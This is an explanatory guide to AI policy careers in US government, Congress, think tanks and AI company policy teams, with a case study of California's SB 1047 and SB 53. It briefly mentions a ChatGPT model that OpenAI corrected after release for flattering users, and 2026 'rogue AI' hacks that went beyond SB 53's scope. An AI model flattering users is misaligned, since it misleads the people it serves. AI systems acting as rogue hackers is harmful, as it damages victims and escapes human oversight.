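# Choosing between AI company policy teams, government and think tanks for a career in AI policy

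## What AI policy work is and where it is done

AI policy work means deciding what rules should govern artificial intelligence and putting them into effect. The rules range from export controls on computer chips to limits on the questions a chatbot may answer. In the United States, people do this work mainly in the executive branch, legislatures, think tanks and advocacy groups, and the policy teams of companies that develop "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable models. The best known of these companies are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many people work in several of these settings during a career. Opinion is divided about the company jobs, which offer early knowledge of the technology but also a salary from a firm that the rules would bind.

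Miles Brundage (2024), who then managed a policy team at OpenAI, counts decisions by both private and public bodies as AI policy, so the term covers company rules as well as statutes. He divides the work into research, implementation and engagement. A researcher might design an international institution for governing AI. Someone in implementation might build the channel through which companies report dangerous incidents to a state agency. Engagement means dealing with people who have a stake in a decision, for instance by discussing the wording of a bill with a senator's staff. One job often mixes all three, and companies, governments and think tanks all employ people in each, so preferring research does not by itself determine where someone should work.

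### The four workplaces

The workplaces differ most in the kind of power they hold. *The US AI policy landscape*, a guide by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, distinguishes between formal and informal power. Formal power is legal authority over money or rules. Informal power is influence over the people who have that authority, through research, argument, coordination or trust.

The executive branch carries out the law. The Executive Office of the President sits at the top, with about 2,000 people in more than 20 offices overseeing a branch of about three million. Most of these offices rely on informal power. For example, a staff member in the Office of Science and Technology Policy might bring agencies together to agree on how to evaluate AI risks, but would not control their budgets. The departments and agencies hold more of the formal power. The Bureau of Industry and Security,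 part of the Commerce Department, decides which AI chips American companies may sell abroad. A typical job there is working out which items to control and for which countries.

About a tenth of White House staff are political appointees, who are chosen by the administration and normally leave with it. The rest are civil servants, who stay on when the administration changes. In the agencies, the vast majority of staff are civil servants. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, appointees have more say over strategy, while civil servants put existing rules into practice.

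Congress writes national laws and sets a federal budget of about $6 trillion. Personal staff work for one of its 535 members, and a junior aide may handle AI alongside many unrelated subjects. Committee staff work for a committee that drafts and amends bills in one area. Bills have to get through committee, so these aides usually work more directly on the text. Nearly all these jobs are partisan. State legislatures have a similar structure, but they often move faster and have fewer technical experts, so one capable aide has more influence.

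Think tanks and advocacy groups have no legal power. A think tank researcher typically turns a technical subject into a recommendation and tries to get it to the right official at the right moment. Advocacy staff do more lobbying, meeting policymakers and organising constituents to call their senators. The results are erratic. Andrew Selee, a former executive vice president of the Woodrow Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, thought that most think tanks "would probably fail most of the time" if they were measured by policies adopted.

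An AI company policy team may include several different jobs. Government affairs staff present the company's position, not their own, to officials and legislators, and can have a real effect on a law. Policy researchers write papers and internal memos. At OpenAI, Brundage's own research projects usually took some months each. Later, as a manager, he spent his days on meetings, memos and comments on other people's drafts. Researchers have some choice of topic, though outsiders may read whatever they publish as the company's official view.

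Other staff write the company's own rules. Frazier and Fuller (2025) discussed how this works at OpenAI on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast on AI and law. Brian Fuller is a product policy leader at OpenAI, and his group is responsible for the rules on what users may ask ChatGPT for. It also advises the teams that build products. A product team sends a sketch of the planned features. People from across the company then list what could go wrong, propose a remedy for each risk, test the remedies, and go back a step if one fails. Fuller said he had never seen this process break down, but he is a current employee, and the host had just brought up a ChatGPT model that OpenAI had to correct after release because it flattered users.

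Rule writers can change a product before anyone outside the company hears of it, which is more direct influence than most policy jobs offer, but they are less able to act against the company's interests. Fuller's group is part of OpenAI's strategy organisation, and Fuller said the two things behind all of the company's decisions are its top-level business goals and the regulatory and policymaking environment. On a company policy team, researchers who publish probably keep the most independence and lobbyists the least.

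The options differ outside the United States. Britain's AI Security Institute is a government body that tests frontier models but does not regulate them. The European Commission's AI Office, in Brussels, has formal power to supervise general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Most published career advice is American, and most US federal jobs require citizenship.

### Four tests for comparing them

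A first policy job matters partly for the career capital it provides, meaning the skills, contacts, credentials and reputation that help in later jobs. An intern in Congress spends much of the day answering the phone and will not specialise in AI, but 80,000 Hours argues that the contacts and the feel for how policy gets made may be worth more than a junior post with "AI" in the title.

Timing also matters. A policy window is a short period in which a previously blocked change becomes possible, often after a shock. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act, which greatly widened government surveillance, about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. People who start learning a subject when its window opens are usually too late to influence the policy. Brundage says that a research paper can also come so early that it is too abstract to act on, or after the decision has been made, and that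 a month can make the difference.

Any job in AI policy can be judged on influence, learning, pay and independence. Influence is the chance of changing an important rule, either by holding formal power or by persuading someone who holds it. Learning is the career capital the job builds, including knowledge of the technology that outsiders lack. Pay includes salary and any shares in the employer. Independence is the freedom to publish, disagree and leave without a heavy loss.

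### California's SB 53, from veto to enforcement

Senate Bill 53, California's law on frontier AI, involved people from all four kinds of workplace. The governor, state agencies and state legislature played the roles that the president, federal agencies and Congress play in Washington. The law grew out of an earlier bill, SB 1047, which failed. Scott Wiener, then a state senator for San Francisco and the central figure in both efforts, discussed the history in *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025). SB 1047 came out of a series of dinners to which AI company employees and start-up founders had invited Wiener because they worried that safety rested on voluntary pledges. The bill would have covered models that cost over $100 million and took at least 10^26 computing operations to train. Their developers would have had to adopt safety protocols, keep the ability to shut a model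 down, and hire outside auditors, all under the oversight of a new state board.

Wiener published an outline in 2023, texted it to likely critics and heard very little back. Even after he introduced the bill in early 2024, there was hardly any debate for about three months. He was asking for comments throughout, so this was when an outsider with a good objection could have changed the text most easily. Serious debate began only later, and Wiener then made large amendments, notably for developers of open-source models.

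By September 2024 the bill had passed both chambers, and the governor could sign or veto it but not edit it. Newsom (2024) vetoed it, objecting in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might prove as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was being used in a high-risk setting. He also asked for rules based more firmly on evidence, which gave Wiener a rough idea of what a second bill would need.

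Newsom then asked three senior figures for a report: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. By Wiener's account, two of the three had opposed SB 1047. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any bill. It recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders check those claims, that the law protect whistleblowers, and that developers report harmful incidents. The co-leads and their writers controlled the text. Reviewers of the draft, including Brundage and Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, could only suggest changes. Nobody involved could make law, but they had informal power because the governor had asked for the report.

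Wiener had meanwhile introduced SB 53 with the two least disputed parts of the old bill, whistleblower protection and a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. On 9 July 2025 the senator's office announced a larger version, with new provisions from the expert report, in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, all advocacy groups, sponsored the bill. Wiener and the senator's staff controlled the drafting at this stage.

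The Assembly's appropriations committee could have shelved the bill without explanation, but it passed a weaker version on 29 August. More cuts followed on 5 September. Six days later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) published an analysis by John Bennett, one of its staff, listing changes it attributed to "opposition concerns". These changes removed the independent audits due to start in 2030 and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also raised the revenue at which the stricter duties apply from $100 million to $500 million, removed whistleblower protection for contractors, and ended the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers.

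Who asked for which cut to SB 53 is mostly unknown. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line*, Wiener's communications director said the changes came out of talks with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener's staff would not discuss individual edits. *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*, from the same newsroom, reports that a later records request produced letters to committees but no direct correspondence with the senator's office. Claims that a particular job shaped the bill's last weeks may well be right, but outsiders have little means of checking them.

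The companies' public positions are easier to establish. Anthropic gave Wiener's office technical help, and KQED's *SF’s Anthropic backs California AI safety bill after Newsom vetoed 1st attempt* reported that it was the first large AI company to endorse SB 53. Anthropic argued in its letter that the bill would formalise what it and several rivals already did, and would stop companies from cutting back on safety to compete. One can read that as help for a good law or as support for a law that required little change from Anthropic. OpenAI wrote to Newsom that a company following federal or international frameworks should count as complying with state rules. The final text partly allows this, since a state agency may accept federal rules that are at least as strict, but no public record ties that clause to OpenAI's letter. Google took no public position, and Meta launched a political fund to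 resist regulation.

Three trade groups (the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association) argued against the bill by citing the expert report's warning against thresholds based on a developer's size, because a small company can build a dangerous model. The bill kept its revenue threshold anyway, and it dropped the audits even though the report had stressed independent checks. The experts had set the bill's general approach of requiring disclosure instead of prescribing safety measures, but they had much less say over its details.

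In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on certain state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate later removed it by 99 votes to 1.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. As before, his formal choice was to sign or veto the bill, but this time his staff had taken part in the late edits, and a governor who has vetoed one version has strong leverage in negotiating the next. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) describes each agency's role. The Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical safety incidents, which developers must file within 15 days. The Attorney General can sue for penalties. The Department of Technology recommends updates to the law every year, and the Government Operations Agency houses the CalCompute project. Wiener recalled long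 arguments over which agency would run the reporting system, and said some of the candidates tried to avoid the job.

Agency staff cannot rewrite the statute, but they decide how reporting works and what to propose to the legislature. People who write rules at companies also gained some influence. SB 53 lets each large developer write its own safety framework, and the company can now be fined for breaking the framework its policy team drafted.

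Debate over the text of SB 53 reopened within a year. In September 2026, after the first "rogue AI" hacks, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that an incident at OpenAI had fallen outside the law, an omission Wiener called a mistake. Newsom responded with an executive order that revived parts of the vetoed SB 1047, according to *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (LAist, 2026). State agencies had until 16 November to study mandatory independent verification, auditors inside the companies, kill switches and wider incident reporting (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). On 10 November, the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on how to implement SB 53 by a group that included Cuéllar and Scott Singer, a lead writer of the governor's report. On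 18 November, the governor's office announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Outside audits, which had been dropped from SB 53 with little public explanation, were back under discussion, and this time state agency staff were responsible for the first drafts.

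## What the career guides recommend, and on what basis

Much of the detailed advice on AI policy careers comes from two nonprofits. 80,000 Hours judges workplaces mainly by how much someone there could reduce the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe, so a reader who cares more about copyright or jobs might rank them differently. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places technical experts in government and think tanks. It also publishes guides to each institution on its website, Emerging Tech Policy Careers, and as a podcast, *Policy Career Guides* (2025).

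Both steer people towards the places where officials and their staff draft or enforce rules. On company jobs the advice is less settled. The verdict in 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), which the organisation substantially rewrote in August 2024, is "it's complicated". Side by side, the guides' judgements look roughly like this:

| Workplace | Influence | Learning | Advancement | Security | Barriers to entry |
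|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive branch | High: legal authority in agencies, access to the president in the White House | How rules work in practice; prestigious White House credential | Slow for junior civil servants | Civil servants outlast administrations; appointees do not | Citizenship for most jobs, slow hiring, often a security clearance |
| Congress | High on committees and in the majority | Lawmaking, politics and contacts, across many subjects | Fast: sometimes two to three years from intern to an influential post | Low: depends on elections | Few formal credentials; a party tie |
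| Think tanks and advocacy groups | Sporadic, occasionally very high | Subject knowledge, policy writing, contacts | Often by moving into government | No rating given | Many think tanks accept non-citizens |
| AI company policy teams | Direct on company rules; on public rules, mixed with a conflict of interest | Among the best for knowledge of AI | Strong, with no timescale given | No rating given | High: skill and sometimes many years of experience |

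The company row fits policy staff only loosely, because 80,000 Hours was reviewing every kind of job at these firms, including engineering.

### Choosing an office in Congress

For work in Congress, 80,000 Hours' rules of thumb are to prefer, all else equal, the Senate to the House, committees to personal offices, and the majority party to the minority. The case for the Senate is that it has 100 members to the House's 435, and its rules let a single member stall a bill or demand concessions. Senators also have more staff. *Capitol Hill staff 101*, a primer from the American Academy of Family Physicians, gives an average of 30 for a senator and 14 for a representative, so a House aide tends to cover more subjects with less time for each.

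The committee rule rests on how closely committee staff work on bills. *Congressional staffing*, an older 80,000 Hours review, supports their importance partly with Senator Ted Kennedy's estimate that staff do 95% of the detailed drafting and negotiating. That is one senator's impression, from 2009 or earlier. Committee jobs are harder to get, and 80,000 Hours describes a common path in which an aide starts in the personal office of a member who is active on AI and later moves to a committee. The Senate rule probably matters less at that point, because House committees average 68 staff and Senate committees 46.

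The majority party chairs the committees, decides which bills get a vote and hires more of the staff. From January 2027 that party will be the Democrats, who won both chambers in the November 2026 midterm elections. The *AI Primer for Congress* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, lists the committee leaders as of May 2026. Tim Scott, a Republican, chaired the Senate banking committee, and Elizabeth Warren was its ranking member, the minority's leader on the committee. Brett Guthrie and Frank Pallone held the same positions on House Energy and Commerce, which has the widest jurisdiction of any committee of its type. Ranking members usually become chairs when their party wins, so a Democratic aide whose bills had little chance of a hearing in 2026 may soon work for the chair who schedules the hearings.

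In its review of government jobs, 80,000 Hours lists committees to target but omits the banking committee, which oversees the Bureau of Industry and Security and therefore the export controls on AI chips. An applicant should start from the issue and look up which committee has jurisdiction over it.

President Trump can still veto what the new Congress passes. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), expects AI to top the agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. A majority can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's agreement, so Democratic committee aides may get more done through oversight than through new laws, at least until the next presidential term in 2029. Republicans lose committee posts but keep the political appointments in the executive branch. For someone with ties to neither party, the midterm result is a fairly weak reason to look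 at Democratic offices first, because changing party later is difficult and control of Congress could change again in 2028.

80,000 Hours claims that three years on a congressional staff are often better proof of practical knowledge of policy and politics than three years at a think tank. Its reasoning is that aides handle large portfolios early, often work more than 60 hours a week when Congress is in session, and depend on relationships with other offices to get anything passed. The drawbacks are low starting salaries and little chance to concentrate on AI. The claim is about what Washington employers respect, which nobody seems to have measured. Employers elsewhere may value the experience less, since congressional aides rarely put their names on what they write.

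### The executive branch

80,000 Hours generally advises against starting in a low-level civil service job, because promotion to a senior post usually takes a long time. It makes an exception for people who have built up a lot of relevant career capital elsewhere. The same review also says that carrying out policy is often a bigger bottleneck than thinking of it, and that even fairly junior experts can make a big difference because decision makers defer to them. If both claims are true, a technically trained applicant offered a job testing models or working on chip controls has a decent case for taking it despite the advice. The advice is more convincing for a generalist who would have to wait years for work on AI.

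This advice emphasizes speed because of a guess about when the main decisions on AI will be made. 80,000 Hours recommends that people who expect them within three to five years move into AI-focused work sooner and choose a short master's degree over a doctorate. Those who expect a longer wait have time to work up slowly through the career civil service, which has traditionally been more secure than other government jobs. That security has weakened, though. The Trump administration dismissed thousands of civil servants in 2025, and some analysts see political vetting entering the hiring process for career posts.

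White House jobs are among the hardest to get. Most staff arrive after years in Congress, an agency or a think tank, and credentials count for more under some presidents than others. Under President Biden, 41% of mid-level and senior staff had Ivy League degrees, compared with 21% in Trump's first term. Most of the jobs require a security clearance, which can take more than a year. 80,000 Hours suggests applying at least nine months before the intended start.

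Rankings of offices can go out of date quickly. 80,000 Hours names the National Security Council as one of the five most promising places in the White House. According to Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a recent executive order on AI security gave the council no role, and its cyber staff were reportedly not central to the drafting. The Office of Science and Technology Policy had a role in much of the order, including a classified test of what AI models can do in cyberattacks. Horizon also noted that a separate national security memorandum involved the National Security Advisor, so the council may have lost less influence than the order alone suggests.

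80,000 Hours rates accidental harm as more likely in government than on most other paths in AI governance, because a bad policy is much harder to reverse than a bad think tank report. An official can also make AI safety look like one party's cause, or reassure the public about risks that nobody has dealt with.

### Think tanks

The Horizon Institute for Public Service's interview with Todd Moss, *How to shape policy from outside government*, helps explain why think tanks get such erratic results. Moss, a former State Department official who now runs a nonprofit on energy poverty, says the failure rate is huge and compares the work to venture capital, where a few successes have to make up for everything else. Most of his own policy work consists of one- or two-page memos, each written for a single official and never published.

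Moss's best example is the US International Development Finance Corporation, a federal agency that he and a colleague, Ben Leo, helped to design while outside government. They first took the idea to Bob Corker, the Republican who then chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, who told them it was terrible. They came back with answers to his objections, and by the third conversation one of Corker's staff was suggesting improvements. The proposal changed a good deal, and Moss thinks this could only have happened in private, because the officials had to feel that the policy was theirs.

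This is believable, but it is one man's account of a success in development finance, and he already knew how government worked. A junior AI researcher would have fewer officials to write to. The secrecy also makes it hard for an applicant to check what a think tank has achieved. Moss suggests asking an interviewer what a particular op-ed was meant to accomplish. A good answer might be that a senator's aide called and a bill changed, or an admission that nothing came of it.

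80,000 Hours expects beginners at think tanks to benefit mainly by building career capital. Many junior congressional aides have worked at think tanks, and new administrations recruit from those that share their politics, sometimes hiring a junior researcher along with their boss. A think tank aligned with the Democrats can therefore supply staff to Congress from January 2027, but it probably won't place many people in the executive branch until 2029.

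### Citizenship, party and fellowships

Only US citizens can hold a security clearance, and most federal jobs require citizenship. Green card holders can get some congressional jobs, though with more difficulty, and many think tanks employ other foreign nationals. Party ties also limit a person's options. 80,000 Hours warns that past association with a party, including a donation, effectively locks a person into that party for many roles. Even registering as a party member can count against someone in strict vetting.

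Fellowships avoid some of these obstacles, especially for people with technical training. A nonprofit typically selects and trains the fellows and may pay their salaries, so a government office gets an expert at little cost. Congress clearly needs such experts. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* points out that few members or aides are close to the latest science, even though the American system leaves Congress to write the laws. It contrasts this with parliamentary systems, where civil servants do more of the policy development.

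TechCongress still places technologists in congressional offices. Its call for January 2026 fellows, reposted in WISP's *Congressional Innovation Fellowship*, offered up to 20 places, half in Democratic offices and half in Republican ones. This split gives applicants from either party a chance, but each fellow works for only one party's office. TechCongress started the year with 16 fellows, whose orientation included planning a committee hearing.

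Horizon's fellowship places people in agencies and think tanks as well as Congress, for up to two years. Horizon says in an advertisement on the job site Rise that more than 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time roles. That is encouraging, but some of them would presumably have found policy jobs anyway, because Horizon picks its fellows from a pool of strong applicants. The advertisement has no figure for similar applicants whom Horizon turned down.

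The Presidential Management Fellowship, once a standard route into federal agencies for people with graduate degrees, is no longer a safe plan. In February 2025, President Trump ordered the government's personnel office to begin closing the programme, though 80,000 Hours still mentions it as a way in.

### The case for and against company jobs

One reason 80,000 Hours gives for joining an AI company is that someone who designs safety rules there can talk to the people and examine the systems that the rules will cover. Other companies may also adopt similar rules. Anthropic published a "responsible scaling policy" in 2023, committing itself to stronger safeguards as its models became more capable, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar frameworks within about a year. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic's policy seems to have influenced them. 80,000 Hours also considers the career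 capital from working at an AI company among the best available for many people who want to work on AI safety.

The main argument against working at an AI company is that most jobs there speed up the development of dangerous systems and leave everyone less time to prepare. 80,000 Hours is unconvinced by the common argument that someone else would do the work anyway, because a company offers a job to the person it expects to do it best, and if the work is harmful, a better employee does more harm. Colleagues may also gradually change an employee's views, through social pressure more than evidence, and a government or independent evaluator may later hesitate to hire someone with a stake in the company.

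How much of this applies to a policy team depends on the job. 80,000 Hours lists some governance research and advocacy, as well as writing the company's rules for releasing models, among the roles that may reduce risk. It is much more doubtful about communications, which it would recommend only if the applicant greatly trusts the company's leaders. Government affairs work seems to fall between the two. Speeding up AI development is a fairly minor worry for people who do not build models. The bigger problem is that companies are helping to write rules for themselves and their competitors. 80,000 Hours covers this conflict of interest in one sentence of an endnote, but it deserves far more weight from anyone considering a policy team.

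80,000 Hours recommends that people who accept a job at an AI company keep friends and savings outside it and be ready to quit. It also advises judging an employer by actions that require sacrifice, such as large spending on safety, and treating what staff say with some caution, because companies tend to hire people who believe in their plans. It has heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety jobs to apply for other roles instead.

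Parts of the review have become outdated since August 2024. Its example of useful work by company governance staff was President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The safety frameworks were voluntary then, but SB 53 has since made them enforceable, which gives companies a reason to promise less in them.

The review draws on three surveys of people whom 80,000 Hours regards as experts. The first was about whether people worried about AI risk should consider jobs that advance the technology, and two more followed over the next couple of years. The review doesn't give the number of respondents or a count of their answers, so "it's complicated" could describe an even split or a clear majority with a few strong dissenters. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the organisation's podcast, has said that opinion is "all across the map". Some advisers whose judgement he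 normally trusts think it would be insane not to take almost any role at a leading company.

### Mowshowitz's objection to career capital

In Wiblin and Mowshowitz's *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents* (2024), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, objected to building more powerful models in order to gain experience or influence for later. He estimated that only hundreds of people, or perhaps the low thousands, were advancing the technology in the most dangerous ways, and he told listeners not to join them because they could learn about AI almost anywhere else. He accepted that people could reasonably take a real safety job at a company they had investigated, provided they would quit if asked to do something harmful.

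80,000 Hours quotes one of the experts surveyed, who had made the opposite calculation. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would add only a six-thousandth to the field's progress, while the safety work that person could do later might be worth much more. The result depends heavily on which researchers one counts. If only a few hundred people do the dangerous work, as Mowshowitz thinks may be the case, each newcomer matters perhaps ten or twenty times as much. 80,000 Hours is wary of the argument because people can use it to justify unethical acts, and it recommends looking hard for another place to build the same skills, but it does not say that the argument is always wrong.

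Neither calculation is very relevant to policy staff, who do not train models, but Mowshowitz's other complaint does apply to them. He is sceptical of career capital in general, and thinks that people who spend years collecting credentials inside an institution come out with different values, though he thought OpenAI might be too new to have some of these faults. The same worry would count against three years in Congress or a junior post at a think tank, and so against much of what the guides recommend. Moss's experience supports building career capital. He credits much of his influence to contacts he has kept up for a decade, some of whom he met when they were congressional interns. Mowshowitz may be right that skilled people can do without credentials in technical work, but his advice looks much riskier in government, where officials rely on people they already trust.

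### What the advice rests on

The guides offer informed judgement, sometimes from very few people. 80,000 Hours' *Think tank research*, an older profile, draws on published sources and interviews with three think tank employees, two of them junior. The newer reviews draw on more experience, but none compares what similar applicants achieved five or ten years after entering different workplaces. Without that comparison, readers cannot tell how much of an aide's success came from working in Congress and how much from ability or luck. Horizon's guides to Congress mostly date from 2023 and 2024, so their information on which members care about AI is more likely to be out of date than their explanations of how committees work.

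The publishers are not independent of each other, either. 80,000 Hours sends readers to Horizon's guides and recommends its fellowship. The two also share a major funder, Coefficient Giving, which gave Horizon its seed money under its former name, Open Philanthropy, according to Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*.

80,000 Hours discloses part of this in an endnote to its company review, which says that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving, is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, and that Amodei owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. The note is attached to a link to one of Karnofsky's articles, so someone who reads only the verdict at the top of the page will miss it.

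## First-hand accounts from people who changed employers

Four people who have worked in more than one of these places have publicly compared them at some length. Miles Brundage worked at the US Department of Energy and in academia before joining OpenAI, then left for the nonprofit world. Jack Clark was a technology journalist, then OpenAI's policy director, then a co-founder of Anthropic. Tantum Collins worked at Google DeepMind and in the White House. Dean Ball moved from think tanks to the White House and back, and joined OpenAI in 2026. They disagree most about how much a person can learn and do from outside an AI company.

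### Access and independence

In career advice written in April 2024, while he was still at OpenAI, Brundage groups industry with government, and academia with civil society (think tanks, advocacy groups and other nonprofits). He admits that this might seem counterintuitive, but he pairs companies with governments because both make decisions about AI every day, and their staff see a new model or a draft bill before outsiders do. Companies know the most about the technology, and governments know the most about which policies are feasible. But staff at both have less choice of topic, because their employer mainly wants help with its own decisions, and they find it harder to publish.

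Academics and nonprofit staff can publish and criticise more freely, and others may see them as fairly impartial. They usually have less money and computing power, and they hear about technical developments later. Brundage adds that some questions get studied only inside companies because company staff notice them first, even though anyone could in theory work on them.

The grouping helps someone who cares mainly about publishing, but it leaves out the conflict of interest. A civil servant may have as little freedom to publish as a company researcher, but does not work for the industry.

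Six months later, Brundage gave up the access. He had spent more than six years at OpenAI, rising from research scientist to head of policy research and then senior adviser on "AGI readiness". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) He gave three reasons for leaving in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*. He lacked the time and freedom to publish on everything he thought important. He wanted to be less biased, and knew that people discounted policy ideas from anyone with a financial interest in the industry. And he had already told OpenAI's executives and board much of what he thought the company needed to do. He found it hard to say which reason mattered most.

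His complaint about publication review, the employer's right to approve or stop what staff publish, is more persuasive because he thought some limits were reasonable in industry and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policy. But the company had become so prominent, and people reviewed its publications from so many angles, that for him "the constraints have become too much". He did not name a paper that OpenAI had blocked or say how long reviews took, so it is hard to tell how much a junior researcher would have noticed the constraints.

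Fortune (2024) linked his departure to an earlier dispute. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had rebuked Helen Toner, then a member of the company's board, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI. This kind of pressure can therefore reach people well above the research staff.

Ball got better terms from OpenAI. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, a podcast interview from June 2026, he said it had been very important to him to keep writing publicly without editorial review by OpenAI, even when he disagreed with its decisions. The company did not ask to review the interview. This shows that a recruit can negotiate over publication, but OpenAI had approached Ball, who already had a newsletter and had worked in the White House. Brundage had the impression in 2024 that senior AI policy researchers were scarce and junior ones plentiful, so most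 applicants probably can't expect the same deal. They can at least ask whether the review covers personal writing and who has the final say.

Although he was leaving OpenAI, Brundage thought that many or most people with the chance to work there should take it. In his view, policy research is better done outside the company more often than safety and security work is, but OpenAI still needs some staff who push for good policy positions. He was writing in his last week as an employee and hoped to find collaborators for a new nonprofit, so he had reasons both to be polite about OpenAI and to stress the value of independent work. He has since founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies.

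### Working in government

In 2019, when Clark was OpenAI's policy director, he told 80,000 Hours that he would mostly encourage someone choosing between OpenAI and the US government to choose the government. OpenAI's staff already agreed on many of the big questions, while the government had few settled opinions on AI and knew little about it. Clark called this advice somewhat self-destructive, since his own team was hiring. But the advice also served AI companies, which he said wanted more officials to whom they would not have to explain so much.

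Clark criticised 80,000 Hours' new guide to US AI policy careers for underrating defence and intelligence work. He expected many of the most worrying uses of AI to arise there, in organisations that had neglected technology for years and were determined to catch up. Niel Bowerman, the guide's author, agreed that national security was central in the United States, though he thought Britain's Ministry of Defence had less power within its government. Later events have supported Clark's view. By June 2026, according to Ball, the intelligence agencies were the main force behind a voluntary federal programme for testing models before release, and most of its details were to be classified.

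Collins had spent five and a half years at DeepMind and a year in the White House when he spoke to Wiblin and Harris (2023), in *Tantum Collins on what he’s learned as an AI policy insider*. His White House job was on the national security team of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. He said that the office has tended to do longer-range work, such as planning how the government should fund cures for a disease. The National Security Council, he added, is closer to senior leaders' decisions, so its staff have more immediate influence but spend more of their time reacting to events. Collins warned that these were "huge generalisations".

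Ball's experience illustrates what long-range work can and can't achieve. He worked in the same office as Collins had and was the main staff author of America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. He wrote it partly for officials at the time and partly for the same people a little later, when he expected them to take advanced AI more seriously. Eleven months after publication, he estimated that the government had done 30 to 40% of what he had hoped for, including work on nuclear energy and on connections to the electricity grid.

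Other decisions went against the plan. The Cognitive Revolution reports Ball's complaint that senior officials had imposed worldwide export controls on frontier models with about 90 minutes' notice. Foreign partners had told him they feared the Americans would cut off their access like this in a dispute. Ball had left government by the time officials imposed the controls, but a drafter who had stayed would have had no formal power to prevent them.

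Collins also found it hard to learn how the White House worked. At Google, documents and videos explained which team did what. In government, people kept much of this in their heads, and the organisation chart could be misleading because some dull-sounding offices were very powerful. Even instructions for the printer might come from a PDF that was half out of date. Most White House staff stay only 12 to 24 months, so spending the first few months working out whom to ask takes up a good part of a newcomer's time there.

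Collins recommended taking a post that comes with a security clearance where possible. Senior officials have clearances, so the meetings and briefings closest to their decisions often include classified material, even when the subject doesn't require it. Once someone has a clearance, later employers can avoid the long wait for one. He suggested that people with many foreign contacts pay a lawyer for an hour before filling in the form, because listing too few contacts can break the law and listing too many creates needless work.

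Collins thought companies could use more policy experts, but that government had a much greater shortage of people who understood AI. He was still working with former DeepMind colleagues on a research project, which gave him some reason to be kind to the company. But he mostly advised technical people to consider leaving companies like DeepMind for Washington.

### Working in a company

Clark described his 2019 job as translation. In interview highlights published by 80,000 Hours, he said that technology companies typically sent a lobbyist or former politician who did not know where the technology was going to talk to officials, while the engineers, who did not know how laws got made, stayed at headquarters. Clark spent perhaps half his time telling policymakers what AI might do over the next four or five years, which they seldom heard from anyone with technical knowledge.

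Jack Clark came to AI policy from journalism. A biography by CSET, the Georgetown think tank where he was later a fellow, calls him Bloomberg's only neural network reporter. Clark said many of his government contacts had invited him in because they read his newsletter, *Import AI*, and not because he worked for OpenAI. Congressional staffers kept telling him they needed more to read. He urged newcomers to write a newsletter on one narrow part of AI policy, though he admitted he was biased.

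That advice is dated in one respect. When Clark's team tried to get a language model to write the newsletter, the result was "entirely wrong". Models can now summarise the week's AI news for a staffer in seconds, so a new writer probably needs original reporting or good judgement to stand out. Writing still gives an employer something to assess. All three OpenAI guests told 80,000 Hours the same, and they wanted applicants to arrive with their own opinions.

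Company policy staff also have to persuade their colleagues. Clark said that engineers tend to think in numbers, and that he had to work hard to make policy seem a reasonable part of their decisions. Collins gave a similar warning to people coming from Washington, who are used to policy coming first. He arrived at DeepMind knowing almost nothing about AI and found it alienating that even lunch conversations were about machine learning. He recommended that policy people decide honestly whether they want to learn enough to tell an important research paper from a trivial one.

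In 2019 Brundage thought OpenAI was large enough for others to notice what it did and small enough for its staff to steer. Clark said it had 100 to 120 people. OpenAI is now far bigger, so a new policy researcher there presumably has much less chance of changing its course than Brundage and Clark had.

Ball nevertheless gave a fairly strong argument for joining a company in 2026. He had not found the White House a good place to think about AI companies as a new kind of political and economic power, whose rise he compared to that of banks in the Dutch Republic and Britain. During his ten months outside government, he had good contacts and plenty of information, but felt he could not get beyond abstract ideas without working in a company.

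Ball's most specific reason was timing. Most AI rules apply when a company releases a model to the public, but the company may use the model internally for months before that, including to speed up its own research. He expects many of the important decisions to be made in that period, when outsiders may not know the model exists.

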